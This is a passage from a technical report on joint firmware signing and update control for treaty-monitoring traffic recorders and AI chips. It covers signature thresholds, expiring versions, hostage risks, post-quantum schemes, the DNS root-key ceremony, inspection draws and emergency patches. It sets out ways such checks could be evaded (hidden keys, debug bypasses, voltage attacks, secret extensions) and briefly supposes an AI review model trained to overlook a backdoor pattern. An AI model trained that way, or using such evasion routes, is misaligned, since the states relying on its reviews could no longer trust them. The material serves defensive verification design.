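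4. It also skips the signature if that name is already in the set, so nobody can count twice.
5. It looks up the signer's public key in the authorised list and verifies the signature.
6. If the signature is valid, it adds the name to the set.
7. If the set now contains k names, it accepts the update immediately. Otherwise it returns to step 3 for the next signature.
8. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

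Suppose bloc A holds keys A1 to A3, bloc B holds B1 to B3, a neutral country holds N, and k is 5. An update arrives with signatures from A1 (twice), A2, A3, N and an unknown signer X, plus a forged one in B1's name. The program counts A1, A2, A3 and N, skips the duplicate and X, and finds the forged one invalid. It rejects the update because only four of the five required signatures count.

The program leaves some risks for the device's designers to handle. It detects duplicate signers by name, so one public key listed under two names would count twice. It does not compare version numbers, so without rollback protection the device would accept any old version that k signers once approved. The list and k must also come from protected memory. If the update could supply them, an attacker could send a list with one name and set k to 1.

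### Separate signatures or one combined signature

The signers could instead produce a single threshold signature. In a common method, the secret key *d* is the constant term of a polynomial,

f(*x*) = *d* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*^(k−1),

calculated modulo a large prime, and signer *i* holds only the value f(*i*). Any k values determine the polynomial and therefore *d*, while k − 1 values reveal nothing about it. The signers never put *d* together. Each uses its share to calculate part of the signature, and the parts combine into one that looks like any other.

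| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the device stores | The signers' public keys, or a hash of them, and k | One public key |
| What enforces k | The device's code | The way the signers divided the key |
| Does the signature show who signed? | Yes | Usually not |
| Does it work on a chip that checks only one signature? | No | Yes |
| Danger during set-up | Someone adds an extra key to the list | Someone keeps a copy of the whole key |

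Separate signatures suit a treaty better than a threshold signature. If a malicious update appeared, each state could see who had approved it, and inspectors could confirm the threshold by reading the device's code and key list. With a threshold signature, inspectors would have to trust that the signers created the key shares properly and that nobody had ever held the complete key. The main advantage of a threshold signature is that it works on existing chips with room for only one signer.

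Storage is not a serious obstacle to separate signatures. Seven public keys for ML-DSA-87, a newer signature scheme, would take up about 18 kilobytes, but the device can store hashes of them instead, as Caliptra does and Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* suggests. A single 48-byte hash could cover all seven keys and k, which would stop an attacker from changing any of them.

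### Caliptra's vendor and owner signatures

Caliptra already requires signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, which is a 2-of-2 threshold with a fixed role for each signer. The CHIPS Alliance specification calls this "dual signature verification of equal imposition", in which the manufacturer vouches for the firmware and the owner authorises the update.

Two rival states could adapt the design by taking one role each. Neither could then change the firmware alone, and the ROM would need no new counting code. But either state could block every repair, and if one state lost its keys, updates could end for good.

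The states could not get the same protection by adding all their keys to the manufacturer's list. An earlier CHIPS Alliance fuse table has room for four manufacturer keys of one type and 32 of another, but these are spares, like OpenTitan's, so a signature from any one unrevoked key of each type is enough. An assessor who sees several keys in a device should therefore ask whether the device requires signatures from all of them or from any one.

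### How many keys it takes to sign or block

An update needs k signatures. If *b* of the n signers refuse, n − *b* remain, and they fail only if n − *b* < k. Blocking therefore takes

*b* ≥ n − k + 1.

If an update needs signatures from k of n signers, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too low. With seven signers and k = 5, two refusals leave five signers who can still approve the update, so blocking takes three. A state that accepted n − k votes in a negotiation, believing this gave it a veto, would not have one.

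The table applies the rule to the seven keys in the example.

| k | Keys needed to block | Fewest signatures an update needs from each bloc | Lost keys that still leave enough signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

At k = 4, bloc A and the neutral country can sign an update without bloc B. They could even approve one that removes B's keys from the list, shutting B out permanently. At k = 5, they have only four signatures and need one from B. Either bloc can then block an update by withholding its three signatures.

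The protection at k = 5 is still weak. If the neutral country cooperated with bloc A, A would need to steal only one of B's keys or bribe one of B's key holders. Raising k to 6 would force A to obtain two, but then the loss of any two keys would end updates.

Counting each bloc's signatures separately works better. If the device requires two of A's three keys and two of B's three, bloc A still needs two of B's keys to cheat, as at k = 6, but each bloc can lose one key without stopping updates. Petrie and Aarne's program would need a second counter, and they note that the approval logic can be more complex.

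They also suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while changing a setting within a permitted range, such as the share of traffic the traffic recorder samples, might require a smaller one. The lower threshold is safe only for data that the device checks against fixed limits. Every code update needs the higher threshold, because new code might be able to change the signer list.

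### Who should have a veto

Aarne and Petrie prefer to openly give each major state or bloc a veto. In their basic design, a small set of "approvers" must all sign every update. They expect major states to insist on a veto because a majority could otherwise change the rules to disadvantage one of them, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly in one country. Smaller states could share a single approver position.

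If every approver has a veto, the one least worried about a risk decides whether the others can act on it. Each added approver also makes negotiations longer, while AI changes quickly. Some states might prefer a vote without vetoes because it lets a large majority restrain one powerful state.

For a traffic recorder, the more immediate problem is that a veto can block repairs. A state that was exploiting a firmware flaw to falsify records could veto the update that fixes it, and hide its motive by claiming to need more time for review. A treaty could limit this by setting a deadline for reviews and requiring a technical reason for each refusal, although the device could not check whether the reason was honest.

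### Updates that expire

Joint signing determines which updates a device will accept, but it doesn't make anyone install them. If the recorder only reports which version it is running, inspectors can see that an operator has ignored an update, and they can complain. A device that is supposed to enforce rules needs something stronger, because its operator could keep the older, less restrictive version.

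Rollback protection does not solve this problem and can create another. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly delays an update until its rivals have installed it. The rivals' chips can't return to the old version, so for a while only the delaying state can break the new rules.

The proposed solution gives each version a limited lifetime, such as three months, which the device measures with its own clock. When the time runs out, the device locks until someone installs a newer version. Early versions might last only a month so that fixes spread quickly.

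Petrie and Aarne suggest getting a similar effect from licences like those in Petrie's earlier design. Each licence would also state the lowest firmware version allowed, and the device would stop if its firmware was older than that. An operator could carry licences to an isolated device by hand, or send them over a data diode, a link that physically works in only one direction. But if a licence lasts three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. If the device counts processor cycles instead of time, an operator could also leave it idle and save up permission to run later.

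Expiry is a more reliable way to shut down a device than a command to stop. As Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what reaches the device and could block such a command. Blocking a renewal would only make the device stop sooner.

If a recorder expires and locks, the data centre can keep running without leaving evidence, which is what a cheating host wants. An AI chip doesn't have this problem, because its computing stops when it locks. The designers could make the network link go down with the recorder, but then whoever withheld the next update could cut off the data centre.

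### Hostages and secret extensions

If the approvers cannot agree on the next version, every device locks when the current one expires. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could extract concessions by threatening to let this happen. The danger is greatest if one state has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign any new version, and its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

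To prevent this, they would let a smaller group of approvers, perhaps even one, extend the life of the current version. But a single approver could then misuse the extension. Suppose version 7 expires on 31 March and all approvers sign a stricter version 8 in early March. One of them secretly signs an extension of version 7 to 30 June and uses it in a few of its data centres. The devices there accept the extension because they cannot detect that version 8 exists.

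The number of signatures required for an extension, *e*, therefore has to avoid both dangers. If each bloc holds *m* of the n keys, a bloc cannot extend alone if *e* > *m*, and it cannot block an extension alone if *e* ≤ n − *m*. Both conditions hold when

*m* < *e* ≤ n − *m*.

With three keys for each bloc and one neutral key, *e* = 4 is the only solution. Without the neutral key, *n* is 6 and there is no solution. Any threshold two equal rivals choose will let each of them either extend a version alone or block an extension the other needs. The neutral signer removes the deadlock but becomes very powerful, since it can help either bloc secretly extend an old version or join it in refusing an extension.

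Three approvers who each hold one key face a similar problem. If an extension requires two signatures, any two approvers can refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

### Four remedies and their weaknesses

Chips could attest to the firmware version they are running. Inspectors could then identify a data centre that kept running an old version past the update deadline, and rollback protection would stop it from installing the new one for an inspection and reverting afterwards. This works only for chips that inspectors can find. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could report some chips as lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.

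Another remedy is to number or timestamp the signatures. Each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or a time to everything it signed and refuse to sign two versions with conflicting lifetimes. An approver that had signed version 8 could no longer extend version 7. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The method fails if the approver has a copy of its key outside the processor, so the other states would need to see the processor create the key. Petrie and Aarne add that proving a party did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

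Transparency logs could support this remedy. If devices rejected any extension missing from a public log, an approver could still sign one but could not keep it secret. Devices would also need to require a signature from a witness the other side trusted, to prevent a split view.

Expiry would be less damaging if an expired chip returned to a "baseline ruleset", a restrictive set of rules that nobody can revoke, instead of locking completely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that these rules could allow any computation on a small enough cluster, along with specific tasks that the authorities had approved as safe, such as running a particular AI model. Anyone threatening to let chips expire would then have less leverage, and a state might accept a system in which it had no veto.

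However, a permanent fallback is hard to repair, because users who benefit from a loophole in the baseline have no reason to install a correction. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later. It is also difficult to decide how much the baseline should allow, since a generous one leaves little for the treaty to control and a strict one hardly differs from locking. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG, and doubt that major states would accept losing frontier AI research indefinitely.

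The last remedy is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The simplest way to create one is to make updates voluntary, because users will install only those that give them more freedom. This stops anyone from using an update to impose abusive rules or hold devices hostage. However, it also means that nobody can force users to fix a security flaw or accept a tighter limit when new evidence of danger appears. A limit that was safe when the states set it might also become too loose as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that had just had a serious AI accident, where states began with very strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more.

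Expiry is probably not worth these complications for the traffic recorder, because inspectors can read the recorder's firmware version during visits and treat an outdated one as a breach. Expiry is more useful for AI chips that must enforce rules where inspectors cannot go.

### When the device does not enforce the rule

None of these thresholds protects a device that accepts code without counting the signatures. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, requires the fixed code that starts secure boot to check the next stage against keys, or hashes of keys, that replaceable code cannot affect.

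Suppose the recorder's ROM checks only the vendor's signature, and the firmware it loads contains the 5-of-7 rule. The vendor can sign new firmware without the rule, and the ROM will start it. The signers might not notice, because the altered firmware could still reject updates with only four signatures. The ROM must therefore count the signatures itself, or start only one fixed version of the code that counts them.

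A hidden second key would have the same effect. The ROM might apply the 5-of-7 rule correctly to every ordinary update but also accept an image with one signature from a key that is not on the list. Tests with missing, repeated or forged signatures would reveal careless counting mistakes but not this key, because the testers cannot produce its signature. Inspectors would have to review the ROM and scan sampled chips, as they would after a key takeover. They would also have to look for debugging functions, since a vendor-signed debug command could bypass the check.

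The joint-signing rule must also cover every component that can affect the result. If the recorder uses a processor whose maker alone signs the microcode, the maker could change the instruction that compares the number of signatures with k. A network card or management controller with vendor-signed firmware could alter the traffic before it reaches the recorder. Using fewer such components reduces the number of vendors that must give up sole signing power.

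A host with physical access could also use the voltage attack described earlier to make the device accept too few signatures. Caliptra's threat model covers this kind of attack on its firmware checks, and the CHIPS Alliance recommends making critical decisions more than once and monitoring the chip's environment. The model excludes attacks that open the chip's package. A state could carry out such an attack, so the recorder would still need a sealed enclosure.

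A fixed key list makes it harder to replace signers. The flexHEG proposal lets an update change the list, but a list that firmware can rewrite depends on replaceable code. One compromise is to leave several empty fuse slots, each for the hash of a new list, and have the ROM fill one only after enough current signers approve. The number of slots would limit how often the states could change signers.

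### Choosing a signature scheme

Joint signing protects against a dishonest signer, but not against a mathematical weakness in the signature scheme. Someone who could calculate secret keys from public ones would have every signer's key, whatever the value of k. A large quantum computer could do this for older schemes such as RSA and ECDSA, so Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures. The states must choose the scheme carefully, because code in ROM cannot switch to a new one later.

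| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Size of one signature | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-384) | Elliptic curves | 96 bytes | Quantum computers |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions | 4,627 bytes | Newer mathematics that researchers are still testing |
| LMS (as in Caliptra) | Hash functions | 1,620 bytes | The signer must never use a one-time key twice |
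| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | About 8,000 to 50,000 bytes | Large signatures and slow signing |

The US government is already moving to the newer schemes. NIST's plan in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the older standards that quantum computers threaten and their replacements. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order from June 2026 requires agencies to use post-quantum signatures on their most important systems by 2031.

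A hybrid scheme reduces the risk of choosing the wrong signature scheme. Each signer signs the same image with two schemes, and the device requires both signatures to be valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* combines ECDSA with SLH-DSA. According to the CHIPS Alliance ROM specification for Caliptra, the manufacturer signs with ECDSA and either LMS or ML-DSA-87. Signatures from five signers using ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 would add less than 24 kilobytes to an update, which is small compared with firmware of several megabytes.

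An assessor should confirm that the device requires both signatures. The earlier CHIPS Alliance fuse table included an LMS setting, and when it was 0, the chip checked only the ECDSA signature.

Each LMS key contains a fixed number of one-time keys. At the size Caliptra uses, there are 32,768, which is plenty for firmware. The signer must keep a record of which ones it has used, because signing two different messages with the same one may let others forge signatures. A signer that restores its records from an old backup could reuse a one-time key by mistake. SLH-DSA avoids this problem, but its signatures are larger.

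### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately led each of them to flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws are mathematical, a software fix cannot remove them. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

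The statement does not name any algorithms, so an assessor cannot tell whether ECDSA or RSA signatures are at risk. Three days earlier, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and that it allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade. A new verification device does not need a stopgap and should not rely on RSA or ECDSA alone.

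The companies told the US government about the discovery first, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. This matters for a treaty because China must consider that the United States may know of a weakness in a scheme that still looks sound to everyone else. If one bloc could forge the other's signatures, it could produce six of the seven signatures, enough to pass a 5-of-7 rule alone. The United States faces the same risk, because Chinese laboratories could make similar discoveries and keep them secret.

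The security of the newer schemes is also somewhat uncertain. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that ML-DSA relies on. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack currently needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. But the Review Group expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

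Schemes that are not yet standards are even riskier. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a recorder with HAWK in its ROM would have needed a new chip.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A device with fixed start-up code has little of this ability, so a hybrid of two signature schemes matters more. ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA would be a cautious choice for a recorder, because both resist known quantum attacks and a new attack on lattice-based schemes would leave the hash-based signatures intact. Each bloc could also choose the schemes for its own keys, since it would suffer most from forgery of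 its signatures, but the ROM would then contain more code for both sides to review.

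## Carrying out a joint update

A joint-signing rule sets how many approvals an update needs, but the signers must still decide what to check before approving it. Suppose American and Chinese data centres each contain 100 traffic recorders running version 7 of the firmware. Each state holds three keys, and a recorder accepts an update only with two signatures from each state. The American company that wrote the firmware proposes version 8, which would let the recorders read a new type of network packet.

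### From proposal to inspection

| Step | Decision | Evidence to keep | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Do both states want this change? | The stated reason, and the source code of both versions | The code changes more than the reason covers |
| 2. Review | Does every changed line serve that reason? | Reviewers' questions and the vendor's answers | A change that nobody can justify |
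| 3. Build | Can each state produce the image itself? | The build tools, settings and image | Two builds on one side differ |
| 4. Comparison | Do both states have the same hash? | Both hashes, signed by both delegations | Any difference |
| 5. Signing | Does each state approve? | Signatures, video and the signing computers' logs | Too few signatures, or one that no log contains |
| 6. Publication | Can everyone get the same image? | A public log entry and a deposited copy | The two states see different logs |
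| 7. Installation | Has every recorder changed over? | Attestation reports from before and after | A recorder still reports version 7, or stops answering |
| 8. Inspection | Do randomly chosen recorders contain version 8? | The draw, the seal numbers and copies of the flash chips | A chip's contents do not match the image |

In step 2, reviewers can focus on what changed between the two versions, because both states have already read all of version 7. Aarne and Petrie suggest that partners who distrust each other justify each design choice in detail, which makes a choice with a hidden motive easier to spot. The vendor could likewise explain each changed block of code in writing. Reviewers must also read the old code that the new lines call, since a one-line change can switch on a function that did nothing in version 7.

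Each state should sign the image it built itself, on an offline computer that recalculates the hash. If the hashes differ in step 4, nobody signs and both sides return to step 3. In step 7, staff could first update two recorders in each country and run them beside two that still have version 7. Given the same traffic, both pairs should produce matching records of the old packet types.

The states would repeat this procedure often, and a process that took a year would be too slow. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that the chemical weapons treaty's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

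### The internet's root-key ceremony

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses, is a well-documented example of shared control over a signing key. The signatures that protect these translations all depend on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA service. About every three months, staff and outside key holders meet in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia, to use it.

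The key sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a routine signing: an administrator, two internal witnesses, a system administrator, two people who each know the combination to a different safe, and three "crypto officers". The officers come from the internet's technical community and are not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. Their procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows.

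1. One safe holder opens the safe with the HSM. The other opens a safe full of deposit boxes.
2. Each officer opens a box together with the administrator, because the lock needs both their keys, and takes out a smart card.
3. Three cards activate the HSM.
4. Staff load Verisign's signing request from a portable drive. To prove that nobody has swapped it, a Verisign representative can read its hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker. The signing computer can instead check its link to the previous request.
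5. The HSM signs, and staff switch it off and seal everything in tamper-evident bags before anyone leaves.

Any three of a facility's seven officers are enough. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets a higher threshold, five of seven, for recovering the secret that protects the key's backups. Under the policy, every smart card also has the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on the safes and the people.

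IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the evidence. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020), for example, includes footage from three cameras, the annotated script, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash.

That ceremony nearly failed because a lock jammed during maintenance on 11 February 2020, the day before it was due, and one of the safes would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a repair and named the replica facility in Culpeper as a fallback. A locksmith expected to drill through the safe in a few hours but needed two days. One of the officers recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the ceremony could go ahead that Saturday evening because three officers were able to stay. The delay did not harm the internet, since the signatures were for the quarter that began on 1 April.

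The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how staff stood in for four outside representatives, who had sent in their deposit-box keys. The staff produced signatures for nine months instead of three, according to The Register (2020). The internet kept working, but the organisation that the representatives were supposed to restrain held enough of their keys to sign without them. A treaty should forbid this, so that if China's signers cannot travel, no one else can use their keys.

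Two other features would not suit rival states. Both facilities are in the United States, and the HSM contains the whole key, which the officers only unlock. If each state signs separately, it can keep its keys at home, film its signing and invite witnesses from the other state.

IANA's planning for a failed change would also suit a joint update. IANA switched to a new DNS root key on 11 October 2026, after more than 95% of the DNS servers that report their status had accepted it, according to ICANN. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's conclusion that the switch went as planned, though some systems were reportedly affected. IANA will not revoke the old key until January 2027, so it can still return to it. The logs on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) show that staff also signed a "back-out" set in April, in case they needed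 to reverse a stage of the change.

The two states could do the same by signing a version 9 that contains version 7's code, then locking it away. If version 8 failed in use, staff could install version 9 at once, whereas rollback protection might reject version 7 itself. The states should not prepare such an image when the update repairs a security flaw, because anyone who stole it could use it to reintroduce the flaw.

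### Nuclear equipment and the random draw

A careful signing ceremony doesn't prove what is inside a recorder in someone else's building. Nuclear inspectors face this problem with radiation detectors. The host fears that a detector will reveal secrets about its weapons, and the inspectors fear that it will show false readings. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check "certification" and the inspectors' check "authentication". Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private.

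The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had rules for detectors that inspectors brought with them. Under the rules of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's joint body, inspectors had to give the host one of each item to examine or buy before they first used a model. The host also had up to five days to examine equipment on arrival. The Commission's rules let the host partly dismantle a detector in the inspectors' presence, as long as it did no damage, and the inspectors could then test the detector again.

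Measuring a real warhead is harder, because the inspectors may see only a red or green light. MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, propose this procedure.

1. Both sides design the equipment together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The host certifies several finished units.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one unit to use and at least one to take home.
4. At home, they take the second unit apart and compare it with the design.
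5. Both sides test the first unit on site, then use it for the measurement.

The host is the last to examine the unit in use, but it cannot know which unit the inspectors will dismantle. Dismantling can reveal a hidden feature that waits for a trigger, which ordinary tests would miss, as Geelhood (2001) points out, unless the host had to supply the trigger.

This is a proposal, though a 2010 exercise tried part of it. The UK government (2012) records that the host in that exercise supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, warns that the method is no panacea. The two units must stay identical after the draw, and inspectors may struggle to ensure this if one remains in the host's building.

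Firmware makes this worse, because a host can change it in minutes. The draw should take place after installation, with inspectors already beside the recorders. To stop either side from choosing the result, China and the United States could each pick a secret number and give the other a hash of it. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers and add them. If the numbers are 8,341 and 2,977, the sum is 11,318, and the last two digits select recorder 18 from the 100 numbered 00 to 99.

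The result is unpredictable if at least one side picks its number at random. Numbers used in practice would have to be much longer, so that nobody could work them out from their hashes. A side that foresaw a bad result might refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should let the other side choose the recorder in that case.

Inspectors then cut the power, seal recorder 18, copy its flash chip and take the recorder home, while a spare replaces it. The host will agree to this only if the recorder keeps no secrets when it is off, which the Los Alamos design principles also require. Traffic records should therefore be stored on a separate drive that stays behind. Both states should cancel the recorder's attestation key, in case the state that takes the recorder apart extracts the key. A sensible model for transport would be IANA's rule for key backups, which treats a key as compromised if couriers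 lose track of the backup that holds it.

### An emergency patch that one side distrusts

Suppose the vendor discovers that a malformed packet of one rare type lets its sender take over a recorder. Either host could use this flaw to falsify records. The vendor offers a patch, but Chinese reviewers suspect a backdoor because the patch rewrites 400 lines when about ten should be enough.

IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be far too slow here. The states would need signers on call and inspectors already on site. Stationing inspectors has a precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. No treaty has set a timetable for firmware, so the hours below are illustrative.

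| Hours | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vendor tells both states at the same moment and supplies the patch and a packet that triggers the flaw |
| 0–6 | Both reproduce the flaw on spare recorders; staff block the rare packet type |
| 6–30 | Each side reviews the patch separately, and the vendor answers questions |
| 30–36 | Both build the image, compare hashes and decide whether to sign |
| 36–60 | Staff install the patch on every recorder |
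| 60–72 | Inspectors draw recorders at random and check them |

The temporary restriction is a simple filter that drops the rare packet type. It must sit inside the recorder's sealed enclosure, or a host could insert malformed packets behind it. It must also block these packets on the link, because a host could hide traffic in packets that the recorder merely ignored.

| Choice | Exposure to the flaw | Exposure to a possible backdoor | Other cost |
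|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at hour 6 without review or restriction | 30 hours | Until someone finds it | None |
| Review first, without a restriction | 60 hours | Only if the review misses it | None |
| Restrict, then review | 6 hours | Only if the review misses it | One packet type blocked for 54 hours |
| Restrict and reject the patch | 6 hours | None from this patch | The packet type stays blocked |
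| Reject both | Indefinite | None from this patch | Inspectors cannot rely on the records |

Without a restriction, China would have to weigh the risk of a backdoor in the patch against longer exposure to the flaw. Suppose it puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, and a backdoor would last 90 days, or 2,160 hours, until the next full review. Signing at once would avoid 30 hours of exposure to the flaw but add an expected 108 hours of compromised records (0.05 × 2,160). If an hour of either does equal harm, review is better whenever the chance of a backdoor exceeds 30 ÷ 2,160, or about 1.4%. With the restriction, waiting does so little harm that China can review the patch even if its suspicion is slight. The restriction also means that a state secretly exploiting the flaw would gain nothing by stalling.

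If China still objects at hour 36, it could ask for a smaller patch that only rejects the malformed packets, or write its own patch and let American reviewers check it. The treaty should keep the restriction in place by default until both sides sign a patch.

An emergency also changes the order of publication. Anyone can compare the old and new images to find the flaw, so the states should log the new hash before installation but release the image afterwards. They should also treat records from before hour 6 as doubtful, including those from earlier weeks, because someone may have known about the flaw before the vendor did.

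### AI review and machine-checked proofs

Reviewing 400 changed lines in 24 hours takes skilled people, whom a treaty body may struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI tools can do part of the work by tracing what each change affects, writing tests and trying to attack the patched code. In the August 2025 final of an AI contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and 18 that were already there. Models have improved considerably since then.

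A clean AI report is still weak evidence that a patch has no backdoor. An attacker can run the same public tools on a malicious patch and rewrite it until none of them flags it, so each state has good reason to keep some of its tools private. Moore's study of management controllers also found that different models detect different things.

Each state also has reason to distrust the other's tools. A government that can compel a chip maker to sign an update might also compel an AI company to train a model to overlook a certain pattern. Submitting an unreleased patch to a foreign company's model would also reveal the flaw being patched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses an AI system that both sides trust, but notes that this depends on favourable developments in the technology. If each state uses its own tools, they need to exchange only their findings,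 which each can check against the code.

Machine-checked proofs need even less trust, because each state can verify every step with its own small checking program, even if a rival's engineers or their AI wrote the proof. Aarne and Petrie consider firmware better suited to such methods than physical defences, and name seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that its code follows its specification, as a promising example. AI systems can now write long proofs of this kind, which makes it more practical to produce a new one for each update.

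The most useful theorem for the disputed patch would state that the patched recorder produces exactly the same output as the old version on all traffic without malformed packets, and that it discards malformed packets without any other effect. If the proof passed, it would rule out a new function in the 400 lines that a secret sequence of packets could switch on, which no amount of testing could do. Both states would have to read the theorem carefully, because a valid proof would be useless if the theorem omitted a packet type. They would also have to trust the compiler and the processor's microcode, unless the proof covered those too. The proof would not reveal a backdoor already in the old version.
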